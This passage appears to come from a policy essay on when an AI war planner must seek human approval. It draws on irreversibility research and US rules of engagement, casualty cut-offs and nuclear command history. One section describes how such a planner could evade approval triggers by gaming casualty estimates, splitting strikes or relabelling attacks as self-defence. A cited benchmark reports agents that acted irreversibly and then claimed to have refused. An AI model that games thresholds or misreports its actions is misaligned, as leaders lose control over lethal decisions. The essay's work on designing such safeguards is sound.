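The argument assumes that information will arrive with time, whether or not anyone acts, and this is often untrue in war. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher made this assumption about land development. A's officers can study the radar's signals without bombing it. But if they need to know how B would react to a first strike on its mainland, A may be able to find out only by striking, and waiting would then give up 10 without revealing B's reaction. In a later article, Hanemann adds that some of the conclusions change when a decision-maker can commit by degrees. For example, A might jam the radar for an hour while its ships pass, though B could find that alarming as well.

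### How machine-learning researchers have tried to measure it

In the worked case, someone had already labelled the strike irreversible. A planner that proposes 400 actions a day needs a way to apply that label itself. Researchers have been looking for one since well before AI agents had much practical use, mainly because they wanted robots to finish tasks without damaging their surroundings.

An obvious measure of irreversibility is whether the agent can still return to an earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave each state a reachability score between 0 and 1, which falls as the route back gets longer and is 0 if there is no route. The agent's penalty could then be 1 minus the score of the state it left. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent breaks one vase, so breaking ninety-nine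 more adds nothing to it. They instead proposed "relative reachability", which is the average loss of reachability across all possible states, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty.

Another approach measures whether the agent could still pursue other goals. The "attainable utility" method penalizes an agent when its actions change how well it could do at a set of other tasks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested this with a single extra task in SafeLife, a game in which the effects of one move can spread chaotically. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewarded an agent for staying able to complete tasks it might receive later. An agent that breaks a vase, for example,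 would lose the reward for being able to put flowers in it.

This is close to what A's leaders care about. They want to know whether a ceasefire and the use of C's bases would still be possible after the strike, but have no wish to rebuild B's radar station. However, an agent rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to stop other people from closing them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes away a person's food because eating it is irreversible. A planner with the same incentive might try to prevent C's parliament from voting on the bases. The 2020 paper's remedy is to count only the options that would have survived if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing.

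These experiments took place in small simulated worlds, and nobody can list every state of a war. Other researchers therefore trained software to recognise irreversibility from examples. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes a 2021 method that uses the order of events. If an agent often sees a whole cup before a broken one and never the reverse, the software classifies breaking the cup as irreversible. It learns only from what the agent happens to do, so it can classify an action as irreversible when the agent just never tried the steps that would reverse it.

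*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduces PAINT, a method that learns to recognize irreversible states from human labels. Every state that follows an irreversible one is irreversible too, so a person can find the moment when things went wrong by checking the middle of a recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. The software then estimates the chance that the robot's present state is reversible, and asks a person to reset the scene when the estimate drops below 0.5. On the harder tasks with objects, it needed only about 100 resets in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. But it needed thousands of labels, was tested only in simulation, and asked for help after the robot was already stuck. Because nobody can reset a war the way a person can put a mug back on a table, a war planner has to ask before it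 acts. Theorists have proved guarantees for agents that consult a mentor before acting.

Later work has made the limits of learned detection clearer. Sorstkins and colleagues estimated the chance that an agent would return to a state within a fixed number of steps, and let the agent take back moves that turned out badly. This reduced falls in a simple cliff-walking game by more than 99.8 per cent. But they found that the crucial component was the ability to take back moves, which is not possible in war.

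In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulations in which they could vary how hard recovery was, and checked every reversibility label by saving the simulated world and searching for a way back. In one task, a robot arm had to stop a cube from sliding off a table. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.976 at predicting falls in the hardest setting. The cube still fell in about 95 per cent of runs, even when a perfect predictor guided the arm, because the arm could not reach round to block it. An accurate warning would likewise be useless to a war planner if it arrived after the missiles had left. Shaik and Venkataraman note that their check works only in simulation. A planner trained on real campaigns would therefore lack this source of correct labels.

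Researchers who work on language-model agents have gone back to having people write down which actions are reversible. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person writes a table of which actions undo which. Before the agent acts, software searches the table for a sequence of undo steps, scores each step between 0 and 1, and blocks the action if the lowest score is below 0.80. In simulated customer service, this improved average task results in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and industry, and stronger models often did worse. The study did not measure how much harm the blocks prevented. The table's practical advantage for A is that a minister could read it and object to a specific line.

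### Nearly everything in war is irreversible

Whichever method A chooses, a strict test would interrupt the planner throughout the day, because every missile it fires is used up and many of them kill people. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recordings of software agents doing ordinary office and customer-service work, and checked how often the agents would have had to stop under a rule requiring them to ask before any action that could not be fully reversed. They would have stopped for 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or about 22 per cent. At that rate A's leaders would receive 87 requests a day instead of eight. The rate for a navy would probably be higher, because a navy destroys far more than an office does.

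A's planner therefore needs a materiality test, which separates the irreversible losses that matter to its leaders from those that don't. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the agent receives the same penalty for any irreversible act, it has no more reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire than to avoid breaking an egg.

A's leaders could list the options they want to keep. In the invented war, the list might include a ceasefire, the use of C's bases, the secrecy of A's codebreaking, B's confidence that it would see a nuclear attack coming, and a reserve of air-defence missiles. An irreversible loss is material if it removes or seriously narrows one of these options. By this test, sinking another of B's warships in the usual waters causes no material loss, but diverting the convoy does.

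The leaders accepted deaths like those of the warship's crew when they approved the campaign, but only within limits. The list should therefore also include a ceiling on expected deaths, with a separate and much lower one for civilians. It may also have to include protections whose reasons are kept from the planner. If B's foreign minister has offered secret talks, for example, the head of government can forbid attacks on a certain embassy's communications without mentioning the offer.

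### When waiting is irreversible too

In Arrow and Fisher's example, waiting a year to decide whether to develop a wilderness left it intact, but a garrison under attack may be lost while a planner waits for political leaders to decide. The OECD notes that benefits as well as costs can be irreversible, and in war delay can cause a greater loss than acting.

In the radar example, B might also have a 30 per cent chance of breaking through the island's defences during the two days of waiting, which would mean a loss of 40 for A (these figures are also invented). The expected loss is 12, so waiting is now worth 10 − 12 = −2, and striking at once, at 0, is slightly better. Striking at once is the better choice whenever the chance of a breakthrough is above 25 per cent.

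Here the machine-learning methods could mislead A, because they usually treat doing nothing as the neutral baseline. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) explain that bad outcomes of the default course do not count as the agent's side effects. That makes sense for a robot that should not snatch food. But A gave its planner the job of defending the island, so a surrender would matter to its leaders even if the planner didn't cause it. The planner should apply the same test to a delay as to a strike, and include both results in its request. It should also look for a holding action that keeps both choices open, such as moving the ships out of the radar's range for two days.

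### Reversible steps that add up

A planner can also lose an option without taking any irreversible step. Suppose it ships one air-defence battery a day from A's capital to the island. Each battery could come back on the next ship, so each shipment counts as reversible. After three weeks, B lays mines across the route. The batteries now can't return, the capital is almost undefended, and A has committed far more to the island than its leaders decided to.

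The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a simple example of this error. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the agent compares each step only with doing nothing at that step, it is penalized for endangering the vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. It would have a reason if it compared its position with the one at the start, when the vase was safe.

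POLAR's scoring rule would have a related problem with the batteries, because it gives a whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. Twenty shipments, each with a 95 per cent chance of being reversible, would score 0.95 and pass easily. If the chances were independent, A could reverse all twenty only about 36 per cent of the time. Even that figure is too high, because a minefield would trap all the batteries together.

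The planner should therefore compare its current position with its position when A's leaders last made a decision, not with yesterday's. It should also check the whole plan before the first step, as it does for escalation thresholds. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Designing for Doubt* that an early irreversible action in a long task limits which corrections are possible later. Checking the whole plan also makes it harder to get around a limit by splitting one large action into small ones.

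### A graded test

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five grades, from "no effect" to "irreversible", and their suggested policy never lets an agent take an irreversible action on its own authority. A's planner could use a similar scale, but it would grade only the action's effect on each option the leaders have listed.

| Grade | Effect on a listed option | Example from the invented war | What the planner does |
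|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Swap the positions of two frigates | Proceeds |
| 1 | A alone can restore the option within a day | Move a reserve air-defence battery a few hours from its post | Proceeds and logs the action |
| 2 | A alone can restore it later, at a known cost | Fire some of the reserve air-defence missiles | Proceeds within a budget set by the leaders, then asks |
| 3 | Restoring it depends on B, C or somebody else | Bomb B's mainland from C | Asks |
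| 4 | Nobody can restore it | Reveal that A reads B's codes | Asks, and offers a more reversible alternative |

The planner would use the scale to grade the action, the plan it belongs to, and the delay that asking would cause. The higher of the grades for the action and the plan would decide whether it asks. If a grade was unclear, the planner would use grade 4, as Waghmare and Sufi do for actions their software does not recognise.

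People will disagree about the grades. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their own ratings with an AI's help, he kept only 75 and raised 67. If experts differ this much about software tools, A's officers and diplomats will also disagree about how patient C is. They should agree on grades for common actions before the war and record their reasons. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly argue that policy should define which actions are high-impact, so that the model does not have to guess from the wording of a request.

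The software that applies the test should also be able to hold back an order. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused it. A planner with this fault could send the bombers and report to the head of government that it was waiting for her answer.

The radar strike gets a 3 because only C can decide whether to keep its bases open to A, and only B can restore its own confidence in its warning network. A delay until morning gets a 1 if A's ships can stay out of range overnight and then return. A delay of two days gets a 4 if the garrison will run out of ammunition by then and those ships carry its supplies. With all three grades in the request, the head of government would know that she can wait until morning to decide, but not two days.

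## Wording the trigger so that it fires when it should

Once A's leaders know which decisions they want to keep for themselves, someone has to describe each one in words that software can apply. The description could be a category, such as "any strike on B's mainland", a numerical threshold, such as "any strike expected to kill ten or more civilians", or a predicted effect, such as "any strike likely to make B attack State C". The US government has used all three kinds of wording in rules for its own commanders, and the history of those rules helps show how each kind would work on a planner.

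### Categories: the rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders on when and how a country's military may use force. American forces have a standing set, dating from 2005, to which commanders add "supplemental measures" for a particular war. Much of the text is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, explains how the rules divide authority. Some measures can be approved only by the president or the secretary of defense. The combatant commander, who typically runs all American operations in one part of the world, can approve others, and officers below that level can approve the rest.

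A weapon or tactic on a reserved list is off limits until the president, the secretary of defense or the combatant commander approves a measure permitting it. Commanders may use any other lawful weapon or tactic until somebody issues a delegated measure restricting it. The numbers 001 to 099 mark actions that need the secretary's approval, according to a partly censored copy of the rules that the Department of Defense (2023) released after a freedom-of-information request.

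A's leaders could copy this arrangement almost unchanged. The planner would move tankers and frigates without asking, because nobody has forbidden it, but could not bomb B's mainland without approval. The weakness is that the arrangement permits any action nobody thought to restrict. Under the American rules for missions at home, troops instead need the secretary's approval for any weapon or tactic that the rules don't already allow. A could use the permissive version in waters where its navy has fought for weeks. The stricter version would suit space and computer networks, where its staff are least able to foresee what the planner will propose.

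The unclassified paragraphs give a few examples of what the secretary must authorize: the use of e-mail or web pages for psychological operations, any tactical deception that involves breaking into information systems, and, in peacetime, any offensive information operation that will affect foreign safety or navigation devices. The main strength of wording by category is that a junior officer can usually tell whether a plan meets these conditions. But categories go out of date. In 2005, e-mail and web pages were the obvious ways to reach a foreign public online. A planner that read the rule literally today could send the same message through a phone app without asking. The rule would last longer if it named the purpose and the audience ("any message to B's public over any network") instead of the tool.

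Where a concern didn't fit a category, the drafters relied on predictions. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs must review a deception plan if, among other things, it could expose sensitive American capabilities or "could be interpreted as demonstrating hostile intent". The rules for defending satellites address a problem similar to that of B's radar. Under them, forces should avoid interfering with another nation's ability to detect strategic missile launches, but only "insofar as practicable", so this is advice to a commander, not a requirement to ask anyone.

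The Army's handbook warns lawyers to be especially careful about requesting a measure that needs the president's or the secretary's approval, because senior officials have already thought hard about such measures. It says that suitable occasions for these requests are "relatively rare". Any headquarters between the unit and the secretary can also reject the request. This reduces the secretary's workload, but he may never hear of a request that he would have granted. The handbook also says that rules should be plain enough to remember under stress. A's leaders might forget the tenth exception to a rule, even if the planner won't, and they need to be able to predict when it will ask them.

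### Numbers: the civilian casualty cut-off

The best-documented numerical trigger grew out of a missed chance to strike the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found him leaving his house in Kandahar. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, the air commander wanted to strike, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator cell, insisted they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him.

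A few months later Central Command held a conference to set acceptable numbers in advance. Gersten gave the example of a limit of six: with four bystanders, the commander could go ahead and the lawyers would have to stand down. In his account, then, the limit both authorized and restrained commanders. Any numerical trigger has both effects, because a planner that must ask at 30 can infer that 29 is acceptable.

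During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any planned strike likely to kill more than about 30 civilians. *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), a New York Times report, draws on a briefing by Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who had commanded the air war. Commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. Allied aircraft carried out about 20,000 strikes in the war, so roughly one in 400 needed his approval. At that rate, A's leaders would get one request a day.

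Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* gives a lower count. It quotes a senior Central Command official who described a list of 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates, which officers briefed "all the way to Bush". American forces hit 20 of them. The official did not explain whether anyone had refused the others. The two counts may also cover different strikes, since the official's list consisted of targets connected with Iraqi command and control, and Moseley's figure may include strikes that arose during the fighting. Moseley ran the air campaign, and his figure is the more direct count of requests. On the public evidence, commanders referred more than 50 strikes and nobody is known to have refused one.

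The figure of 50 is easy to confuse with Human Rights Watch's count of 50 air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its target. Those were not necessarily the strikes that went to Rumsfeld. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, as saying he had recommended 50 strikes on such targets.

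Garlasco said a strike on Saddam Hussein that would kill up to 29 people was "not a problem", but at 30 the staff had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush. Gordon and Human Rights Watch have the rule starting above 30. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reproduces a question from Senator John Kerry that put the limit at 50, probably by mistake, since the question cited Gordon's article, where 50 is the number of strikes. Kerry asked whether the rule still applied in Afghanistan, and the Pentagon's answer is missing from the public record. The difference between "30" and "more than 30" would rarely matter to a human staff, but software would apply the rule exactly as written. If the rule said "more than 30", a planner looking for the best strike that needs no approval would have a reason to find one with an estimate of exactly 30.

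By 2011 the limit was called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. In the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, it varied with the target. Gersten, by then a deputy commander of that campaign, told Defense Daily that a target like Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30, while a low-level commander would typically have had a value of zero. For most targets it stayed at zero through much of the Obama administration, until the government relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. A commander whose strike exceeded the value had to appeal to a higher level, in some cases to the secretary of defense or the president.

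Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for a value of 15. He said that "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. This could mean that approval had become a formality, or that officers brought him only their strongest cases.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that it had not found the values "to be either effective or useful". Two former officers gave fuller reasons. Gersten argued that a fixed number does not reflect the confusion and speed of combat, and that commanders train all their lives to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. David Deptula, a retired general, objected specifically to the value of zero. He said it was stricter than the law of war and prolonged the campaign, which gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

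Civilian-harm researchers wanted to keep the number or something like it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called it a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about which casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, said that strong evidence linked lower values to better outcomes for civilians, though the article doesn't include that evidence.

Garlasco was more sceptical because he didn't trust the estimates. When he selected targets in 2003, he and his colleagues relied on old census figures, and nobody afterwards compared the predicted deaths with the actual ones. The Pentagon replied that its method was rigorous and that it was generally impractical to compile statistics on what one estimating tool contributed. Larry Lewis, who had written a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, thought such statistics both practical and necessary,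 because he and others had seen predicted harm differ from actual harm.

These complaints about bad estimates are a better reason to improve the estimates than to abolish the limit, because abolishing it also removed the requirement to ask a superior. Garlasco said that the military had moved on to a wider cycle of training, casualty tracking and investigation. That cycle may well protect more civilians than the limit did, but it does not by itself specify which strikes a senior official must see.

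A numerical trigger can't work if the estimate is missing or badly wrong. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that in 2003 the staff did not produce adequate estimates for all the strikes on Iraqi leaders, because they thought there was no time. Human Rights Watch investigated four of those strikes, which killed 42 civilians. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul also set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted, killing more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A limit of 30 or 100 would not have changed his decision, because nobody had counted the people inside.

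### Predicted effects: Presidential Policy Directive 20

A trigger based on a category of action or a casualty count works poorly for hacking, because computer networks are connected and an attack can have consequences far from its target. In 2012 President Obama signed a top-secret directive, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* (Presidential Policy Directive 20), which made presidential approval depend on an operation's likely consequences.

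The directive required specific presidential approval for any cyber operation "reasonably likely to result in 'significant consequences'". It defined these as any of the following:

- anyone's death
- "significant" retaliation against the United States
- "significant" property damage
- "serious" harm to American foreign policy
- "serious" harm to the American economy

Only the first item is close to a bright line. A single death is enough to meet it, so someone has to predict whether anyone will die but not judge how serious the harm would be. The other items depend on "significant" or "serious", which the directive does not define. The second also requires a forecast of what an enemy will do, which makes the rule weakest against inadvertent escalation.

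"Reasonably likely" doesn't specify a probability. Suppose an operation has a 30 per cent chance of provoking retaliation. An official could defensibly read the phrase as "more likely than not" and go ahead, or as "a chance that a reasonable person would worry about" and call the White House.

The directive's wording gave this judgment to the head of the department or agency conducting the operation, so the official with the strongest interest in going ahead decided whether the president had to approve. Other departments had some chance to object, because the agency had to coordinate its plans with them and unresolved policy disputes went up to committees of senior officials.

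An emergency exception covered imminent or ongoing attacks when there was no time to reach the president. The secretary of defense, or another agency head with the relevant authority, could then order a defensive operation if it was necessary to prevent imminent loss of life or damage of national importance, and if other measures were inadequate or too slow. The operation had to be non-lethal and no larger than the threat required, and the official had to report it to the president as soon as feasible.

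The exception also reversed the usual test by requiring that an emergency action be "reasonably likely not to result in significant consequences". Suppose "reasonably likely" means a chance of at least 60 per cent, and an operation has a 50 per cent chance of significant consequences. The main rule doesn't require the president's approval, because the operation is not reasonably likely to cause such consequences, but it also fails the test for an emergency action, because it is not reasonably likely to avoid them. The position of "not" therefore matters when the consequences are uncertain. A's leaders would want the stricter form for their most serious triggers, so that the planner may skip the request only if there is good reason to expect no harm.

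The directive had two other features worth copying. The requirement for presidential approval applied to intelligence collection as well as to attacks, and to some operations that the rest of the directive did not govern, so an agency couldn't avoid it by calling an attack something else. The government also had to obtain consent from any country where it expected effects and any country that hosted the American computers it would use, except in self-defence or when the president had approved the operation. In the invented war, a similar rule would require C's agreement before bombers took off from C for B's mainland, and nobody would have to predict how C's parliament would react.

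President Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018. An administration official declined to describe its replacement, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*. The government did not publish the replacement, which later became known as National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said it allowed the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. By his account, the memorandum mainly changed who decides, and outsiders can't tell how it now words the requirement to take an operation to the president.

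Supporters of the change thought the old process was too slow. Senator Mike Rounds told CyberScoop that the directive was "ineffective" and "bureaucratic in nature", and hoped that its replacement would let the United States respond faster. Jason Healey, who had worked on cyber policy in George W. Bush's White House, accepted that looser controls had obvious advantages. But he warned that an operation might hit the wrong target, spread further than intended, or take place during a diplomatic negotiation that the operators knew nothing about. A's planner would be in this last situation if B's foreign minister had secretly offered talks for Thursday. Joshua Geltzer, a former National Security Council official, sympathised with the wish to give agencies more power, as long as someone still weighed the other interests at stake.

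In *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who worked at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argued that the fear of escalation might be overblown. They pointed out that a state needs time to work out who attacked it, and more time to build a tool for the target it wants to hit in return. They thought that even an attack on a power grid was unlikely to create the same pressure to escalate as a physical attack. This argument does not help A with its radar, because it rests on the contrast between hacking and weapons that reliably destroy things. Their remedy, standing rules of engagement for Cyber Command, is more widely useful. It would let officials settle their concerns about escalation in advance and write them down, replacing some predictions about individual operations with categories that everyone had already agreed on.

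The operations were secret, so outsiders could not check how often the directive had delayed useful ones or stopped dangerous ones.

### How a planner could avoid asking

The officials who wrote these rules were not dealing with software that can compare thousands of versions of a plan. If A has trained a planner to win the campaign, each request for approval takes time, and a plan that needs no approval will often score better than one that does. The planner may learn to favour such plans without anything like an intention to deceive.

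An estimate can fall below a limit for good reasons. *Targeting and Collateral Damage* (2003), a set of slides from a Pentagon briefing two weeks before the invasion of Iraq, gives the example of a military headquarters next to civilian housing. Planners first rate the potential for collateral damage as high. They can then lower the rating to low by choosing a smaller bomb or a different fuse, moving the aimpoint, changing the direction of attack, or striking when few people are nearby. If these changes really protect the people in the houses, the limit has served its purpose even though nobody had to consult political leaders.

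But a planner that tries many versions of a strike will also find some that lower the estimate of civilian deaths without lowering the deaths. Suppose a strike would kill more than 30 civilians, and the estimating software wrongly puts such a strike under 30 one time in five (an invented rate). If the planner tries ten equally deadly versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The planner then proposes that version. The public accounts of the 2003 war do not include the estimates, so we cannot tell whether they bunched at 28 and 29.

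This problem is worst when the planner supplies the estimate. Whether an action crosses a threshold of 30 then depends on the planner's learned judgment, even though the threshold itself is exact. The agency heads under Directive 20 had a similar power, but they at least had to coordinate with colleagues who might disagree.

A should therefore have a separate team, with its own software, make the estimate. The team would receive the target's coordinates, the weapon and the time of the attack, and nobody would reward it for the campaign's success. It would give a range, and the top of the range would count against the limit. If the planner submitted several similar versions of a strike, the highest estimate would apply to all of them unless the team could identify a real difference, such as a smaller bomb. The team would also need its own data, because two estimators that rely on the same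 old census will make the same mistake. After each strike that A could investigate, someone would compare the prediction with the result, as Lewis and Garlasco wanted the Pentagon to do.

Splitting an action into parts gets around a limit even when every estimate is accurate. The 2003 rule applied to each strike separately, so twenty strikes with an expected 29 deaths each could have killed 580 people without a single request to Rumsfeld. A's planner could likewise disable B's warning network by jamming one radar, cutting the power to another and bombing a third, with each step too small to trigger consultation.

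The remedy is to keep a running total of related attacks. Software can't rely on the planner to identify which attacks are related, because the planner might leave out the connection. It can instead group attacks on the same network, or in the same small area, that occur within a few days of each other. The total should reset only when the leaders have reviewed it. If it reset every midnight, a planner could stay under the limit by scheduling half of an operation for 11 p.m. and the rest for 1 a.m. When the total is near the limit, even a minor strike will trigger a request, which may annoy the head of government. But she will be deciding about the whole series, which no single strike had given her a reason to review.

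Relabelling an action as self-defence is harder to detect. Under the American rules of engagement, none of the reserved measures limits a unit commander's right to defend the unit. Some exemption is necessary, because a ship's captain can't wait for the president while a missile is in the air. But the exemption also covers "hostile intent", which includes the threat of an imminent use of force, and under the rules imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". According to the handbook, the line between self-defence and carrying out a mission is not always clear. Because B's radar guides missiles toward A's ships, a planner could classify bombing the radar as self-defence and never apply the rule about B's mainland, much as MacArthur found a reading of his orders in Korea that let him advance.

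A could narrow the exception by letting the planner destroy only missiles and aircraft already on their way to A's forces. The sites that launch or guide them would stay under the normal rules. A could also have intelligence officers, rather than the planner, keep the database that records whether a site is a coastal radar or part of the nuclear warning network. The planner could propose a correction, but the trigger would use the old label until a person accepted the new one.

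The planner should ask when the category is in doubt. This rule also needs careful wording, because a planner that must ask whenever its own confidence is low may send the leaders too many requests or learn to report high confidence. Doubt should be defined by signs that other software can check: a blank entry in the target's record, conflicting entries in two databases, or an estimate whose range crosses the limit. In Mosul, a rule that treated two days without video as doubt would have sent the strike on the snipers to a higher level. The same rule would produce many false alarms in a week of bad weather, so A might apply it only where civilians live or where the target could have a nuclear role.

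### Rewriting a vague trigger

A's leaders might have begun with this instruction:

> The planner must ask before any dangerously escalatory strike.

Two officers could read it and disagree about most of the planner's proposals. A testable version, with invented figures, could look like this:

> The planner must obtain a decision before any attack, whether with weapons, by jamming or through a computer network, if:
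>
> 1. any target is on B's mainland;
> 2. intelligence officers have listed any target as serving, or possibly serving, B's nuclear forces or their warning network;
> 3. the top of the independent estimate is ten or more civilian deaths, or would bring the total since the leaders' last review to 40 or more; or
> 4. the records needed to check conditions 1 to 3 are missing, disagree, or contain a change that no officer has approved.
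>
> Attacks on the same network, or within five miles of each other, count as one attack if they take place within 72 hours. The planner may destroy, without asking, a missile or aircraft already approaching A's forces. This exception does not cover the site that launched or guided it.

The rule still needs an authority, a time limit and a default. Its conditions, though, no longer depend on the planner's opinion of what is dangerous, and A's staff can work out in advance what it should do in a particular case:

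| Proposed action | Must the planner ask? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb the coastal radar | Yes | It is on B's mainland, whatever its purpose |
| Jam a radar ship that one database lists as coastal defence and another as early warning | Yes | The records disagree |
| Bomb an ammunition store on the island, with an estimate of 1 to 12 civilian deaths | Yes | The top of the range is above the limit |
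| Bomb three buildings in one island port an hour apart, with at most four civilian deaths expected at each | Yes | They count as one attack, with up to 12 deaths |
| Shoot down a missile approaching a frigate | No | The exception applies |
| Sink a warship in the usual waters, with no civilians nearby and the total well below 40 | No | No condition applies |

The new wording covers less than the old instruction appeared to. If the planner sank that warship with a type of missile A had never used before, none of the four conditions would apply, so A's staff would have to add a fifth condition for the first use of any type of weapon.

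## Who must answer, how fast, and what silence means

Under the rewritten rule, the planner must ask before it bombs the coastal radar. A's leaders still have to settle who may answer, how long the planner waits, and what it does if no answer comes. The US Air Force faced the same questions in the 1950s, when it wanted its bombers in the air before anyone could be sure an attack was real.

### Bombers that turned back

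The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, from 1958, describes the Air Force's problem. Early warning was poor, the government had no rapid way of reaching a decision, and nobody had authority to launch the bombers on alert. Under the Air Force's solution, crews would take off on warning and fly toward their targets, but turn back at a set point unless they had received the "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. In a real war the other 5 per cent would have turned back by mistake, which would have been much less harmful than continuing to their targets without an order.

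The Air Force called this system positive control. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, crews who received the "go" word still had to check the order with their base, rule out a decoy and wait for a further confirmation. Their commanders could call them back at any moment until the bombs fell.

The arrangement also let the Air Force launch bombers without first asking permission. Its chief of staff had already told the bomber commander to launch automatically in an emergency, and informed the other service chiefs afterwards. He could defend this because take-off did not commit anyone to an attack. He ruled out doing the same with missiles because they could not be recalled if the alarm proved false.

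"Positive control" has another meaning, and confusing the two could be dangerous. Some writers on nuclear command use it for the assurance that weapons will always work when a leader orders their use, and "negative control" for the assurance that they will never work otherwise. In that sense, the turn-back rule is mainly a negative control. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses "positive control" more as the Air Force does, for procedures that keep crews from taking off or arming weapons without authority. If A's leaders asked an engineer for "positive control," the engineer might build a planner that was very good at making sure strikes happened. The leaders should write out the rule they want, which is that no attack may proceed without an authenticated order.

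### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told a Senate committee that a government wants its nuclear weapons always to be available, even after a devastating attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority (*On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017). He calls the conflict between these two demands the always/never dilemma. Measures that help with one often harm the other. For example, a force that cannot fire without permission may "fail impotent" if an enemy kills the people who can give it. Feaver and Kenneth Geers, a cybersecurity analyst, also describe a third demand, that civilians keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones.

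Three kinds of safeguard serve the "never" side. Authentication proves that an order came from its claimed sender. *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen*, in Time, reports that two bomber crewmen as well as the pilot had to authenticate the signal. Two-person rules prevent anyone from working alone within reach of a weapon. Missile crews also monitored one another from miles away and could block a launch that nobody had ordered. Coded locks, which the Americans call permissive action links, keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code.

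A planner needs versions of all three. It must be able to tell the defence minister's approval from a forgery by B's hackers. The lock is probably the most useful. The network that passes orders to A's bombers could reject any order for a listed action that lacks a release code. The planner would not hold the codes, so if it misread the rule, it could not act on its mistake.

The bombers lacked this protection for years, so the turn-back rule depended on the crews' obedience. Burr (2010), who edits declassified documents for the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, cites a former pilot who recalled that no electronic lock stopped a B-52 crew from arming and dropping its bombs.

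Strict controls also lead to evasion. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who can't do their jobs under tight rules invent work-arounds that their superiors don't know about. If A's release codes take an hour to arrive, some officer will eventually request ten in advance and store them for later use.

### Permission given in advance

None of these devices helps if the president is dead. President Eisenhower dealt with this through predelegation, which is advance permission to act under stated conditions without asking again. In 1957 he authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when the urgency of the situation "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President", or by someone entitled to act for him. Feaver and Geers report in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that he wrote parts of the instructions himself.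 He also wanted the commanders briefed in person so that they would all understand the text the same way.

Advance authority for commanders to use nuclear weapons began with air defence in the mid-1950s and later widened to other kinds of attack. Eisenhower approved instructions for top commanders in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between his presidency and Gerald Ford's.

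Much of the text remains secret, but the published parts contain four limits that A could copy:

- The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* requires both a nuclear attack that has "in fact occurred", confirmed by procedures the president has approved, and a complete loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs.
- A 1957 draft restricts the response to the size and number of weapons necessary, according to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*.
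- The same draft requires an immediate report to the president.
- The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells the commander to warn his crews that they may be recalled before they reach the target.

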